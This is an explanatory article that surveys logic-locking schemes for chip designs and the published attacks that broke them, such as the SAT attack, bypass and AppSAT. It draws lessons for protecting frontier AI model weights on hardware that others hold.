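# What broken hardware obfuscation schemes teach about protecting frontier AI model weights

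## What does logic locking do, and what has it to do with AI model weights?

Logic locking protects the design of a computer chip with a secret key. The designer alters the circuit so that it gives correct results only when the right key is stored in the chip's memory, and withholds that key from the companies that manufacture, package and test the chip. Researchers have proposed many such schemes since 2008, and other researchers have broken many of them. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) attributes the failures to reliance on methods without provable security.

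Companies that train AI models have a related problem. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers would like chips that compute with the weights and never release them, even when the chips are in another company's building. The most ambitious proposal is a "secure weight module", a sealed, tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, think it is probably several years from production. Designers of logic locks have spent eighteen years trying to keep a secret inside a chip that opponents can hold, and the people who attack the locks publish their results.

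### Who holds what on the way to the customer

The great majority of chip companies own no factory. They design chips and pay a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung to make them. In *Keynote*, a survey of the field, Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues count about 1,350 of these "fabless" firms, including Qualcomm and Broadcom.

Engineers at the design house describe what the chip should do, and software translates the description into a netlist, the list of the chip's gates and the wires between them. (A gate is a tiny circuit that computes one logical operation, such as AND or OR, on a few bits.) The design house locks the chip by adding the key-dependent logic to the netlist before drawing the layout. The layout is the geometric plan that the foundry needs for its masks, the stencils for printing a chip's layers.

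The foundry receives a complete drawing of the locked chip. It can work out the locked netlist from the drawing and make as many chips as it likes, but it does not have the key. The company that tests and packages the chips doesn't have the key either, since a factory test for defects can run with no key loaded. The finished chips go back to the design house, which writes the key into each one and sells them. A buyer then has a working chip with the key inside, but no drawings. To get the netlist, the buyer has to take the chip out of its package, strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and use software to reconstruct the circuit. Firms sell this as a service, and Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation*, report successful reconstructions of leading companies' products.

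Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022), in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, concede that a major foundry would risk its reputation and its contracts by cheating, but point out that many smaller foundries around the world take on prototypes and low-volume jobs. They also admit that academics know little about what chip companies fear. Government interest is easier to document, since DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a programme to develop locks that would protect GPS chips from an untrusted foundry.

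Locking attracted this attention partly because the alternatives protect against fewer attackers. Camouflaging uses gates that look alike under a microscope, but the foundry has to know which is which to build them. Split manufacturing divides the chip's layers between two factories, but it doesn't stop a buyer from examining the finished chip under a microscope. When Chakraborty and colleagues compare five techniques, only locking guards against theft by every party they consider: the suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, the firm that assembles the blocks into one chip, the foundry, the test house and the end user. This protection is theoretical and assumes a sound lock and a safe key.

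### EPIC, the first lock

Roy and colleagues introduced the idea in *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". Their lock consists of key gates, which the designer inserts at random places in the netlist. Each key gate takes two inputs, the wire's original signal and one bit of the key. An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged when the key bit is 0 and flips it when the key bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse.

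In a small example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the designer adds three key gates to a circuit, and the correct key is 100. With that key, all three gates pass their signals through unchanged, and the circuit behaves as it did before. A wrong key flips the signal on at least one wire, and errors reach the output. The designer can also add inverters, gates that flip a signal, further down the wires. An XOR followed by an inverter computes the same thing as an XNOR, so a reverse engineer can't always work out a key bit from the type of its gate.

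Other designers used different hardware for the same purpose. Aksoy and colleagues illustrate a variant that hides a three-input OR gate by replacing it with a programmable table. The table has eight entries, one for each combination of inputs, and those entries are the key. Setting them to 11111110 makes the table an OR, and other settings make it any other function of three bits.

Shamsi and colleagues put locking into a formula. Write c_o(i) for the output of the original circuit on input i, and c_e(i, k) for the output of the locked circuit on the same input with key k. A lock is correct if there is at least one key k* such that

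c_e(i, k*) = c_o(i) for every input i.

A key of l bits has 2^l possible values, so an attacker cannot try every value of a 128-bit key. EPIC also gives a more formal argument. An attacker has to find a key that makes the locked circuit match the original on all inputs, and formulas that combine "there is" with "for all" are in general extremely hard to solve. But the SAT attack avoided the general problem and recovered keys with a modest number of well-chosen queries to a working chip.

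EPIC also had to deliver the key securely. All chips of one design are made from the same masks, so they contain the same lock and open with a common key, which a single dishonest customer could pass to the foundry. The designer therefore builds its own public key and a circuit for RSA, a standard public-key cipher, into every chip. When a chip first powers up, it uses physical randomness to generate its own pair of keys, one public and one private. The foundry reads out the chip's public key and sends it to the designer. The designer encrypts the common key so that only this chip can decrypt it, signs the result and sends it back. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the common key and starts working.

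This arrangement lets the designer control how many chips go into service. Even a foundry that learned the common key could not activate surplus chips, because it could not forge the designer's signature. However, the 2008 protocol contained a mistake that let an attacker retrieve the key. According to Engels and colleagues, Maes and colleagues published that attack in 2009, and the journal version of EPIC corrected the protocol in 2010.

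However the key reaches the chip, it has to be stored there. Locking schemes assume tamper-proof memory, which an opponent cannot read even with the chip in a laboratory. Chakraborty and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about this, because vendors already sell memories of a few kilobytes with sensors and protective meshes that erase the contents when someone tampers with them, and a lock needs only a few hundred bits. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), another survey, lists building such memory securely as still a matter of research. Engels and colleagues raise a problem that better memory would not fix. A chip normally reads a cryptographic key when it needs it and then clears the copy, but a locked circuit malfunctions without its key, so a copy has to stay in ordinary registers for as long as the chip is on.

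### What locking is supposed to prevent

Authors of locking schemes make up to three promises, and a scheme can keep one of them while breaking the others.

The main purpose of logic locking is to stop overproduction. A foundry could make ten thousand more chips than the designer ordered, but they won't work without activation, so nobody will buy them.

Preventing design theft takes more than preventing unauthorized activation. The thief wants the original netlist and may not care about activating chips. He can find the added logic and remove it without learning the key, or he can find the key and fix its values permanently into the netlist. Shamsi and colleagues observe that a designer who only wanted to keep end users from activating chips could leave the logic unchanged and add a small circuit that switches on the power when it receives a key unique to that chip. But anyone with a microscope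 could then recover the design. They are more interested in mixing the key with the chip's function so thoroughly that nobody can separate the two.

Papers on attacks often treat these two aims as one. The SAT attack's inventors counted EPIC as broken once they had the common key. Engels and colleagues object that this key is enough for reverse engineering but not for activating surplus chips, which EPIC's delivery protocol still prevents. However, a foundry with the unlocked netlist can make new masks and print a version with no lock, though black-market sales would have to cover the high cost of the masks.

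Of logic locking's three promises, stopping malicious changes seems to have the least support. It is an indirect benefit, and not every scheme claims it. Someone who wants to plant a hardware Trojan, a harmful alteration made during design or manufacture, has to find a good place for it, and a circuit he can't understand offers no obvious one. This argument is reasonable, but a saboteur may not need to know the circuit's exact function. He may only need to know which block is the multiplier or where the instruction register sits, and Shamsi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field had no formal analysis of whether a locked circuit hides that much.

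### The two standard attackers

Researchers test locks against two standard attackers, and much of the disagreement over whether a scheme is secure comes from assuming different ones.

The oracle-less attacker has only the locked netlist and knowledge of which locking method the designer used. A foundry making the first batch of a chip is in this position, because no activated copy exists yet.

The oracle-guided attacker also has an oracle, a working, unlocked chip that accepts any input and returns the correct output. A buyer can easily become such an attacker by purchasing two chips, opening one to extract the netlist and querying the other. The foundry can too, once the product is on sale. For an ordinary commercial chip, then, attackers mostly lack an oracle only until the product is released, so a lock that holds only against oracle-less attackers doesn't protect it for long. Military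 hardware may be an exception, since Engels and colleagues note that working samples can be nearly impossible to obtain. Leaked test data, which gives the correct outputs for a fixed list of inputs, acts as a limited oracle.

The usual oracle-guided model assumes that the attacker can set and read the chip's internal registers, so they can test each block of logic separately. The published attacks still work without that access, but considerably more slowly. The model also assumes that the attacker can't open the oracle and probe its wires. Shamsi and colleagues say that if the attacker can probe even one point of their choice, a secure lock with low overhead should be impossible. Engels and colleagues think that ruling out probing makes little sense when the attacker is a foundry, which has a laboratory for exactly this kind of inspection.

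### What model weights are, and where they are exposed

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, many times over. Training sets the weights. In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examine how to protect them from thieves ranging from amateurs to states.

Model weights are a file, which makes them easier to protect in one respect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off every laptop. But the file has to be available in five settings: training, research, internal use, serving the public over the internet, and installation on a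 customer's premises.

Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and point out that a thief who steals the weights gets the result without doing any of the research. Many safety restrictions are also encoded in the weights, and a thief can remove them with a small amount of further training.

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply with them. From then on, their safety depends on the machine, which often belongs to someone else and may be in a cloud company's data centre, on a customer's premises or at an internet provider. The current defence is to use trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine.

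| | Logic locking | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The circuit's function, behind a key of a few hundred bits | The weights, plus the short key that decrypts them |
| Where it sits during use | The key stays in on-chip memory and registers while the chip is on | Decrypted weights are inside the AI chip while it computes |
| Who holds the device | The foundry, then any buyer | The developer, a cloud company or a customer |
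| What an opponent can query | A working chip bought on the market, without limit | The model, within limits that its provider sets |
| Whether one leak is final | Yes for the design; for surplus chips, only if every chip accepts the same key | Yes for that model |

The comparison in the last row fits least well. EPIC's protocol gives the chip designer a second defence against overproduction after the common key has leaked. A developer whose weights have leaked has no similar defence and can only train a better model, because the copied one runs on any suitable hardware without anyone's signature.

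### How far the comparison goes

Logic locking differs most from weight encryption in what the attacker can see. A foundry has the whole locked circuit, which must remain functional, with each key bit wired to a particular gate. An attacker can study the circuit, simulate it, and compare its outputs with those of a working chip. A stored weight file is normally encrypted with a standard cipher such as AES, and the encrypted file contains no circuit to study. Attacks that recover a lock's key from the netlist therefore don't apply to the encryption of weights at rest.

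Including a cipher in a lock does not by itself make the lock as strong as the cipher. Aksoy and colleagues examined an earlier scheme in which a built-in AES circuit fed the key gates. The AES circuit's only input was the key, so it always produced the same output, and the lock underneath was an ordinary one with a fixed key. They showed that an attacker with a working chip could separate the cipher from the design and recover the original circuit without breaking AES. For anyone protecting weights, this is a warning about the point where the cipher's output passes to the working hardware.

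The two problems also differ in the size of the secret. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about thirty billion times the length of a 256-bit key. That makes the weights much harder to move unnoticed than a key, which can leak through a very narrow channel. This advantage shrinks once the developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted copy on someone else's machine, because the model's security then depends on a key as short as those used in logic locking. An opponent who has the file and extracts the key from the chip has the model.

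An attacker can use correct answers from an unlocked chip to eliminate wrong keys until he recovers the exact circuit. Answers from an AI model do not reveal its weights in this direct way, but an attacker can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues treat distillation as an open problem that even a perfect secure weight module would not solve. The nearest equivalent in chip research is approximate recovery, which produces a copy that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. Most locking papers concern exact recovery, so they are less useful for understanding distillation.

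Logic locking is more relevant to the hardware that protects the weights. A locked chip and a chip that decrypts weights both hold a secret that an opponent may be able to reach, and both come from the same kind of supply chain, since the leading designers of AI chips also rely on outside foundries. The locking literature also contains many examples of designers overestimating the security of their own schemes. Engels and colleagues describe a field without a common attacker model, in which designers claimed provable security on loose arguments and other researchers soon broke their schemes. Designers of weight-protecting hardware could easily make the same mistake. According to Gekker and colleagues, the hardware modules that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys rest on decades of research into which operations are safe to expose, and nothing comparable yet exists for running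 AI models.

The failure of a logic lock is therefore weak evidence about the security of encrypted weights if its key gates revealed the key. It is much stronger evidence if someone read the key out of the chip, or if the designers underestimated the attacker's equipment.

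## How did the SAT attack break the first locks, and what did resisting it cost?

Early designers judged a lock by how many keys an attacker would have to try. *Threats on Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small circuit with 20 inputs and 80 key bits, where testing every key on every input would take 2^100 trials, more than any computer can run. An attacker with an unlocked chip doesn't need to run them all, because each of the chip's outputs gives evidence about the key, and a well-chosen input can rule out most of the wrong keys at once.

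Rajendran and colleagues were already recovering keys from unlocked chips in 2012. Factories check a new chip for wires stuck at 0 or 1 by looking for an input that makes the fault show at an output. Rajendran's team similarly looked for inputs that made a key bit show at an output, applied them to a working chip and read off the bit. They also proposed a defense, strong logic locking, which held for three years. It places the key gates where they interfere with one another, so that an attacker can't read one bit without knowing another.

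### A lock with two key bits

Guin and Subramanyan (2019), in *Logic Locking*, illustrate what went wrong with a lock small enough to check by hand. The original circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, and computes (a AND b) OR c. The designer adds two XOR key gates:

output = ((a AND b) XOR k1) OR (c XOR k2)

With the correct key, 00, the circuit behaves as before. The two key bits interfere with each other because an OR gate outputs 1 whenever either input is 1, so k1 affects the output only if the other input, c XOR k2, is 0. To make it 0, the attacker has to set c equal to k2, which they don't know. Finding k2 first is no easier, since that requires knowing k1.

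If the attacker sets a, b and c to 0, the formula reduces to k1 OR k2. The working chip returns 0, and an OR gate returns 0 only when both its inputs are 0, so both key bits must be 0. This one query rules out the keys 01, 10 and 11, although the attacker could not have read either bit separately.

Other queries are less useful. The chip outputs 1 for the inputs 101, 011 and 111, and those three results eliminate only the keys 01 and 11. An attacker who stopped there and guessed 10 would have a circuit that gives the wrong output whenever c is 0, which is half of all inputs. To do this on a real chip, the attacker therefore needs a way to find useful queries and know when to stop.

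### How the attack chooses its queries

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, solved both problems with a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. A circuit translates easily into such a formula, with a variable for each wire and a few short conditions for each gate.

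The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked circuit, with the same input i but different keys p and q, and asks for values such that

c_e(i, p) ≠ c_e(i, q),

where p and q must both agree with every answer the chip has given so far. If the solver finds such an input, at least one of the two keys is wrong. The attacker puts the input to the working chip and adds the answer to the list of conditions. This eliminates p or q or both, along with every other key that would have given a different answer. Then the solver looks for another input on which two surviving keys disagree.

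The SAT solver eventually proves that all the surviving keys give the same output on every input. The correct key must be among them, because its outputs always match the chip's, so any surviving key unlocks the design.

The solver only has to handle the inputs on its list, not all inputs at once as in EPIC's formal argument. Each step can still be hard in theory, since satisfiability is difficult in the worst case. But Guin and Subramanyan point out that modern solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables, and that chip designers routinely use them to check circuits.

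If nobody interrupts it, the attack always ends with a working key. A designer can only try to make it take too long. Xie and Srivastava, in *Anti-SAT*, write the total time as the sum

T = t_1 + t_2 + … + t_λ,

where λ is the number of queries and t_i is the time the solver needs to find query i. A lock can resist by raising λ or by raising the individual t_i, and designers have tried both.

### What fell in 2015

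Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published locking schemes and found all six vulnerable. They decrypted 418 of 441 locked circuits, or 95%. When the attack did not finish, a variant could still reveal some of the key bits. Adding more key gates gave limited protection. Xie and Srivastava note that even when locking added 50% to a circuit's area, the attack unlocked 86% of the test circuits on average within ten hours.

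These results assume the usual oracle-guided attacker, who has access to the chip's internal registers. Under that assumption, they were about as bad for the designers as they could have been, because the locks tested included the 2012 remedy.

Camouflaged chips were broken in the same year, because an attacker can treat the unknown type of each look-alike gate as part of a key. Identifying the gates in five larger test circuits by brute force had been estimated to take 10^10 to 10^41 years. A solver-based attack very similar to that of Subramanyan and colleagues took less than 2,500 seconds on every circuit. El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, who published that attack, later studied chips whose internal registers the attacker cannot reach, in *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (2017). Designers had assumed that blocking access to those registers would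 protect a chip.

One answer can eliminate so many keys because it relates key bits to one another. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, work through a circuit with four inputs and a three-bit key. The first answer eliminates four of the eight possible keys, and three answers determine the key. Across conventional locks, they find that the number of queries grows roughly linearly with key length, whereas designers had hoped it would grow exponentially. A longer key sometimes reduces the number of queries, for instance when the new key gates affect several outputs and a single answer reveals more of the key.

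But a few circuits resisted the attack. Guin and Subramanyan report that the most resistant was a small one called c2670, even though the test set included multipliers and the DES cipher, which look harder to attack. They attribute this to an AND tree, a cascade of AND gates that outputs 1 only when every input is 1. If each input of the tree has a key bit, nearly every query produces a 0 under nearly every key, so the attacker learns almost nothing from most queries. Guin and Subramanyan put the average number of queries for a tree with N inputs at 2^(N−1), half the number of possible keys.

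### Locks that give away one key at a time

In *SARLock* (2016), Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues published a lock that produces this effect on purpose. It adds a small comparator that flips the output when the input equals the key in the chip, unless that key is the correct one. Such locks are called point-function locks because each wrong key causes errors at only one or a few input points.

Xu and Shakya (2017) give the truth table for a version with three input bits and three key bits. The correct key is 110, and a cross marks each wrong output.

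| Input | Key 000 | Key 001 | Key 010 | Key 011 | Key 100 | Key 101 | Key 110 (correct) | Key 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ✗ | | | | | | | |
| 001 | | ✗ | | | | | | |
| 010 | | | ✗ | | | | | |
| 011 | | | | ✗ | | | | |
| 100 | | | | | ✗ | | | |
| 101 | | | | | | ✗ | | |
| 110 | | | | | | | | |
| 111 | | | | | | | | ✗ |

If the attacker queries 111, the answer contradicts key 111 and no other. Every other wrong key also needs a query of its own, so the attacker has to make seven queries to be certain. A chip with a wrong key, meanwhile, is wrong on one input in eight. Both figures change by the same factor as the lock grows:

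| Bits compared | Queries needed | Errors with a wrong key | Time at a billion queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 input in 8 | 7 billionths of a second |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |

At 64 bits the SAT attack is infeasible. But a chip loaded with a random wrong key and run on a billion random inputs a second would also take an expected 585 years to produce an error, so for most purposes it is unlocked. Such a lock would suit an AI accelerator especially poorly, because neural networks already run on rounded arithmetic and would tolerate such rare errors.

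Anti-SAT, the lock proposed by Xie and Srivastava, has a different construction. It contains two blocks of logic, g and its exact opposite. Both receive the same n wires X from the circuit, but each first XORs them with its own half of a 2n-bit key. The block's output is

Y = g(X ⊕ K1) AND NOT g(X ⊕ K2),

where ⊕ is XOR applied bit by bit. If the two halves of the key are equal, the two blocks always disagree and Y is always 0. If the halves differ, Y becomes 1 for some inputs and flips a wire in the main circuit.

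Xie and Srivastava prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Let p be the number of inputs for which g outputs 1. For a given X, a wrong key produces an error only if its first half is one of p values and its second half is one of the other 2^n − p. One query therefore eliminates at most p(2^n − p) keys. There are 2^2n keys altogether and 2^n correct ones, so

λ ≥ (2^2n − 2^n) / (p(2^n − p)).

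If g is an AND gate, p is 1 and the bound is exactly 2^n. With n = 3, there are 56 wrong keys and each query removes at most seven, so the attacker needs eight queries. Each query can rule out more wrong keys in Anti-SAT than in SARLock, but Anti-SAT also has more wrong keys.

The proof is correct, but it counts the queries needed to eliminate every wrong key, and an attacker needs only one correct key. Anti-SAT has many, since any key with equal halves works. Zhong and Guin showed that if the attacker suitably restricts one half of the key, a single query determines the rest. The small example above suggests why. The seven keys that one query removes all share the same first half, so if the attacker has already fixed that half, the query leaves only the correct second half. Applying the same restriction to the other half leaves the search exponential. The attacker must know which key bits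 belong to which block, but that is a much weaker obstacle than 2^n queries. Zhong and Guin apply a similar restriction to CAS-Lock, a relative of Anti-SAT, and reduce the number of queries to one that grows linearly with key length.

Attackers also didn't need the unlocked chip to find the added block. In *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT*, Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues (2016) used the netlist's structure to locate it in every variant, within two minutes for circuits of up to 22,000 gates.

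### Why a lock can't have both

It would be natural to hope for a cleverer lock in which wrong keys fail often and each query still eliminates very few of them. A short calculation rules this out. Take the truth table above and suppose that every wrong key errs on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, so that each wrong key's column contains at least that share of crosses. Counting the same crosses by row, the average input must contradict at least a fraction ε of the wrong keys, and some input must do at least as well as the average. This stays true after each query, for whichever wrong keys remain. With a key of l bits, an attacker who always makes the best query therefore needs at most about

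(l × ln 2) / ε

queries. For a 128-bit key whose wrong values all fail on at least 1% of inputs, that is fewer than 9,000. The formula also grows in proportion to the key length, which fits what Zhong and Guin found in conventional locks.

A lock that requires an astronomical number of queries must therefore have some wrong keys that give the correct output for almost every input. But the calculation counts only queries, not the time needed to find the best query or a surviving key, so a lock might still resist the attack by making those searches too slow for the solver.

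*CycSAT* (Zhou, Jiang and Kong) puts the error rate at only 2^−n for both SARLock and Anti-SAT, and concludes that such a lock needs a traditional one alongside it to stop people from guessing a key. SARLock's designers had already proposed this combination. In their design, the traditional lock makes the circuit fail often under most wrong keys, the point function slows the SAT attack, and a scrambling step mixes the two keys.

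A combined lock defeats an attacker who insists on the exact key. It is weaker against one who will accept an almost correct key, because some wrong keys always have the ordinary part right and only the point-function part wrong. In the version that Xu and Shakya describe, with n bits for each part, 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible keys have the correct ordinary part, and the attacker needs to find only one of them.

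### Three attacks that accept a wrong key

In the bypass attack, Xu and Shakya choose an arbitrary wrong key and leave it in place. With SARLock, that key fails on a single input. To find that input, the attacker can use a solver to list the inputs on which two wrong keys disagree, at most two for SARLock, and then check a working chip to see which key is wrong on each. The attacker then adds a small circuit to the stolen design that detects the bad input and flips the output back. For a 64-bit input and one affected output, the formula in the paper gives 128 extra gates. Xu and Shakya carried out the attack on SARLock, on Anti-SAT and on SARLock combined with strong logic locking, and report that it ran quickly and added little area or delay.

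The repair circuit grows in proportion to the number of bad inputs. Bypassing a lock whose wrong keys fail on millions of inputs would take millions of comparators, which would be impractical. But the SAT attack works well on such a lock. Xu and Shakya state that strengthening a lock against one of the attacks weakens it against the other.

Shen and Zhou's *Double DIP* gets past the combined lock in a different way, by requiring each query to eliminate at least two wrong keys. The ordinary SAT attack spends nearly all its time on the point function, eliminating wrong keys one at a time. In SARLock, no query can eliminate two keys through the point function alone, so every query the solver now finds must also test the ordinary lock. When no such queries remain, the ordinary part of the key is correct. Shen and Zhou report that this takes few queries and yields a circuit that matches the original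 except on one or a very few inputs.

If the ordinary lock has more than one correct key, Double DIP can need about as many queries as the original SAT attack, unless the attacker can separate the two parts of the key. *Bit-flipping*, an attack from 2018, starts by separating the key bits into these two groups. According to *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, it then uses the SAT attack on one group and a bypass on the other, and produces a fully correct circuit in much less time than competing attacks.

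AppSAT makes no assumption about how the lock is built. According to Azar and colleagues, it runs the SAT attack and pauses at intervals to test the current key on random inputs. If the key makes errors, AppSAT adds those inputs to the solver's conditions. If the key's error rate is below a chosen limit, AppSAT stops and accepts the key. Random testing is good at exposing keys that fail often, since a key that errs on 1% of inputs has about one chance in 23,000 of passing a thousand random tests. It will practically never expose a key that errs on one input in 10^19, but such a key is good enough for almost any buyer. Guin and Subramanyan say that AppSAT works well against SARLock.

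The three attacks came out in 2017, about a year after SARLock, and all of them need a working chip. None of them breaks the guarantee behind SARLock and Anti-SAT, which was that the SAT attack would need exponentially many queries to find the exact key. The designers had treated that guarantee as though it meant the chip was secure, but an attacker who adapts to the defence doesn't need the exact key.

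The harm an almost-correct key does depends on what the lock was meant to prevent. A thief who wants the design can study it or put it into a new chip despite one error in 10^19. Someone with surplus chips from a dishonest foundry may still be unable to unlock them, because under EPIC's corrected protocol each chip checks the designer's signature before it accepts a key. A low error rate over random inputs can also hide a serious failure, since a processor that fails on only one instruction is unusable if its operating system needs that instruction to start. "Stripped-functionality" locks applied this idea by letting designers choose the inputs on which the circuit goes wrong, but other researchers soon recovered the keys of some of these locks from the circuit itself.

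### How much a long key is worth

A lock's designer usually advertises the length of its key. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, measures how much of that length remains after an attacker's queries. He counts exactly how many keys still agree with all the answers and takes the base-2 logarithm, which gives the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the two-bit example above, one query cuts the count from four keys (two bits) to one (zero bits). Thornton applied the method to seventy locked circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware security benchmarks, and in every one the remaining uncertainty was below the advertised key length.

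Point-function locks would do very well if judged by how many keys survive an attack. After a billion queries, a 64-bit SARLock key has lost less than a billionth of a bit of entropy. Yet a thief with a random wrong key still has a chip that works. A high count of surviving keys shows that the key is secret, but it shows that the function is secret only if those keys make the chip compute noticeably different things.

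### Making each query slow

Other designers tried to make each query take more computation to find, rather than increase the number of queries. Shen and Zhou were sceptical in 2017 because, although satisfiability is hard in the worst case, nobody has a general method for producing hard cases. Ciphers such as AES give solvers a hard problem, but only if the attacker can't separate the cipher from the rest of the circuit.

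One proposal wired loops into the circuit, so that a gate's output could affect its own input. Its designers called the result "SAT-unresolvable" because the SAT attack seemed to need a circuit without loops, like an ordinary logic block. Zhou and colleagues found that the designers had not tried the attack on even one example. The published attack program would have failed, but only because it began by sorting the gates in order from input to output, which never finishes when there is a loop. The attack did not need this step.

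A circuit with a loop can oscillate or store a value, which may cause the solver to return a wrong key or repeat the same query forever. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues added a condition that rules out any key that leaves a loop in the circuit. This assumes that at least one correct key leaves no loop, which is reasonable when the original circuit had none. In their experiments, the modified attack efficiently decrypted the looped circuits, including ones that also had a conventional lock.

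Full-Lock, a later design, was meant to increase the solver's running time, and some circuits locked with it had withstood fifteen days of computing. Researchers then found a better way to translate the lock into a formula, which let the solver break such circuits in seconds. They also proposed a strengthened version that resists their improved attack. It may well be stronger, but the evidence is still that known solvers using known translations take a long time to break it.

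A slow solver run doesn't necessarily mean the attacker has learned little. Zhong and Guin found that on c6288, a multiplier that is hard for the SAT attack, most of the time goes into the last step, proving that no further useful query exists. The number of queries before that step is modest. An attacker willing to skip the proof and test the key on random inputs could avoid much of that work, which is the same compromise AppSAT makes.

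### The limit on any lock with an oracle

The results so far concern particular locks, but Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) proved a limit that also applies to future designs in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*. A lock is exponentially approximation-resilient if the effort needed to obtain a nearly correct copy of the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the lock. For large classes of Boolean circuits, no such lock exists when the attacker has an oracle.

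The proof draws on computational learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computing it takes to learn an unknown function. For some classes of function, such as circuits of small fixed depth, learning algorithms can build a close approximation from the function's outputs. An attacker can therefore ignore the lock and learn what such a circuit does by querying a working chip. Even a lock that revealed nothing through its netlist would not prevent this, because the chip has to give customers correct outputs.

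The theorem assumes the attacker has the oracle, so it doesn't apply to a foundry with only the locked netlist. It covers large classes of circuits but not all of them. Ciphers, for example, are designed so that their answers are useless for learning the function. The theorem rules out exponential protection, but a weaker lock might still be hard to defeat in practice. "Nearly correct" in learning theory usually means correct on most randomly drawn inputs, which may not be the inputs a customer cares about.

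Shamsi, Pan and Jin also show that locks can provably both resist exact recovery and achieve a weaker guarantee, which the paper calls "best-possible" approximation resilience, with extra hardware that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. Polynomial growth can still require a lot of silicon, as it does for universal circuits, which hide everything about a function except its size.

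For a chip that holds AI model weights, resistance to exact recovery would keep the weights secret but would not prevent distillation. The theorem of Shamsi, Pan and Jin is about Boolean circuits, so it doesn't settle how hard it is to imitate a large neural network. It does suggest looking for protection against imitation outside the lock, such as in limits on how many queries a customer may make.

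## How were keys recovered from the circuit alone?

A foundry with no unlocked chip to query can't run the SAT attack, but it has the locked netlist. Many locks leave clues in the netlist, called structural traces, that point to the key or to the lock's position.

The logic that a lock adds often behaves differently from the logic around it, because it has to recognise one rare input or produce a signal that almost never changes. Designers rely on synthesis software to blend the lock into the rest of the circuit as it converts a circuit description into an efficient set of gates. But that software is designed to save area and power rather than hide the lock, it applies much the same rules every time, and attackers can use it too.

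### A signal that is almost always 0

The rare errors that protect SARLock and Anti-SAT from the SAT attack also make these locks easy to find. In an Anti-SAT lock whose block g is a 64-input AND gate, g outputs 1 on about one in 1.8 × 10^19 random inputs, and the complementary block outputs 0 just as rarely. Both blocks feed a single gate, so one of that gate's inputs is nearly always 0 and the other is nearly always 1.

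Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues explain in *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* that an attacker can use this extreme bias to find the lock's output in the netlist. Fixing that output at 0 disables the lock and gives the attacker the original design without the key. Xie and Srivastava had proposed extra key gates to disguise the Anti-SAT block, but an attack built on AppSAT isolated the block anyway. SARLock is no harder to remove, because its added logic connects the key inputs directly to the signal that flips the output.

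### Stripping part of the function

SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit intact beside the added logic. In 2017 Yasin and colleagues proposed stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), which damages the circuit on purpose so that a thief who removes the lock is left with a faulty design.

*Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) gives the example of a small circuit with inputs a, b, c and d, which outputs 1 if d is 1 or if at least two of the others are. The designer picks a secret pattern, 1001, and changes the gates so that the output is wrong for that pattern only. A "restore unit" then compares the inputs with the key and flips the output when they match. With the key 1001, this flip corrects the error. With the key 1111, the circuit is wrong on both 1001 and 1111. If the restore unit is removed, the circuit is still wrong on 1001.

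One wrong output among billions is little protection, so SFLL also lets the designer damage every pattern that differs from the key in exactly h positions. For a key of k bits there are C(k, h) such patterns, where C counts the ways of choosing h positions out of k. But each query to a working chip is then more likely to hit one. Yasin and colleagues prove that security against the SAT attack falls to

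k − ⌈log₂ C(k, h)⌉ bits.

For a 64-bit key compared with 64 inputs, the formula gives:

| Positions that differ (h) | Damaged patterns | Errors if a thief removes the restore unit | Security against the SAT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 input in 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 bits |
| 8 | 4.4 billion | 1 in 4.2 billion | 31 bits |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^18 | about 1 in 10 | 3 bits |

SFLL has the same trade-off between error rate and query count, but it lets the designer choose the balance. The team also fabricated an ARM Cortex-M0 processor with the lock and reported that SFLL added 8% to area, 5% to power and 0.5% to delay. They claimed that SFLL thwarts "all known and anticipated attacks".

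### What the proofs left out

The proofs in the SFLL paper cover attackers who eliminate keys by querying a working chip, attackers who try to make single key bits show at the output, and attackers who cut out the restore unit. For the first kind, the proof gives the chance that a query hits the secret pattern. With a 64-bit key and h = 0, a billion queries have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting it.

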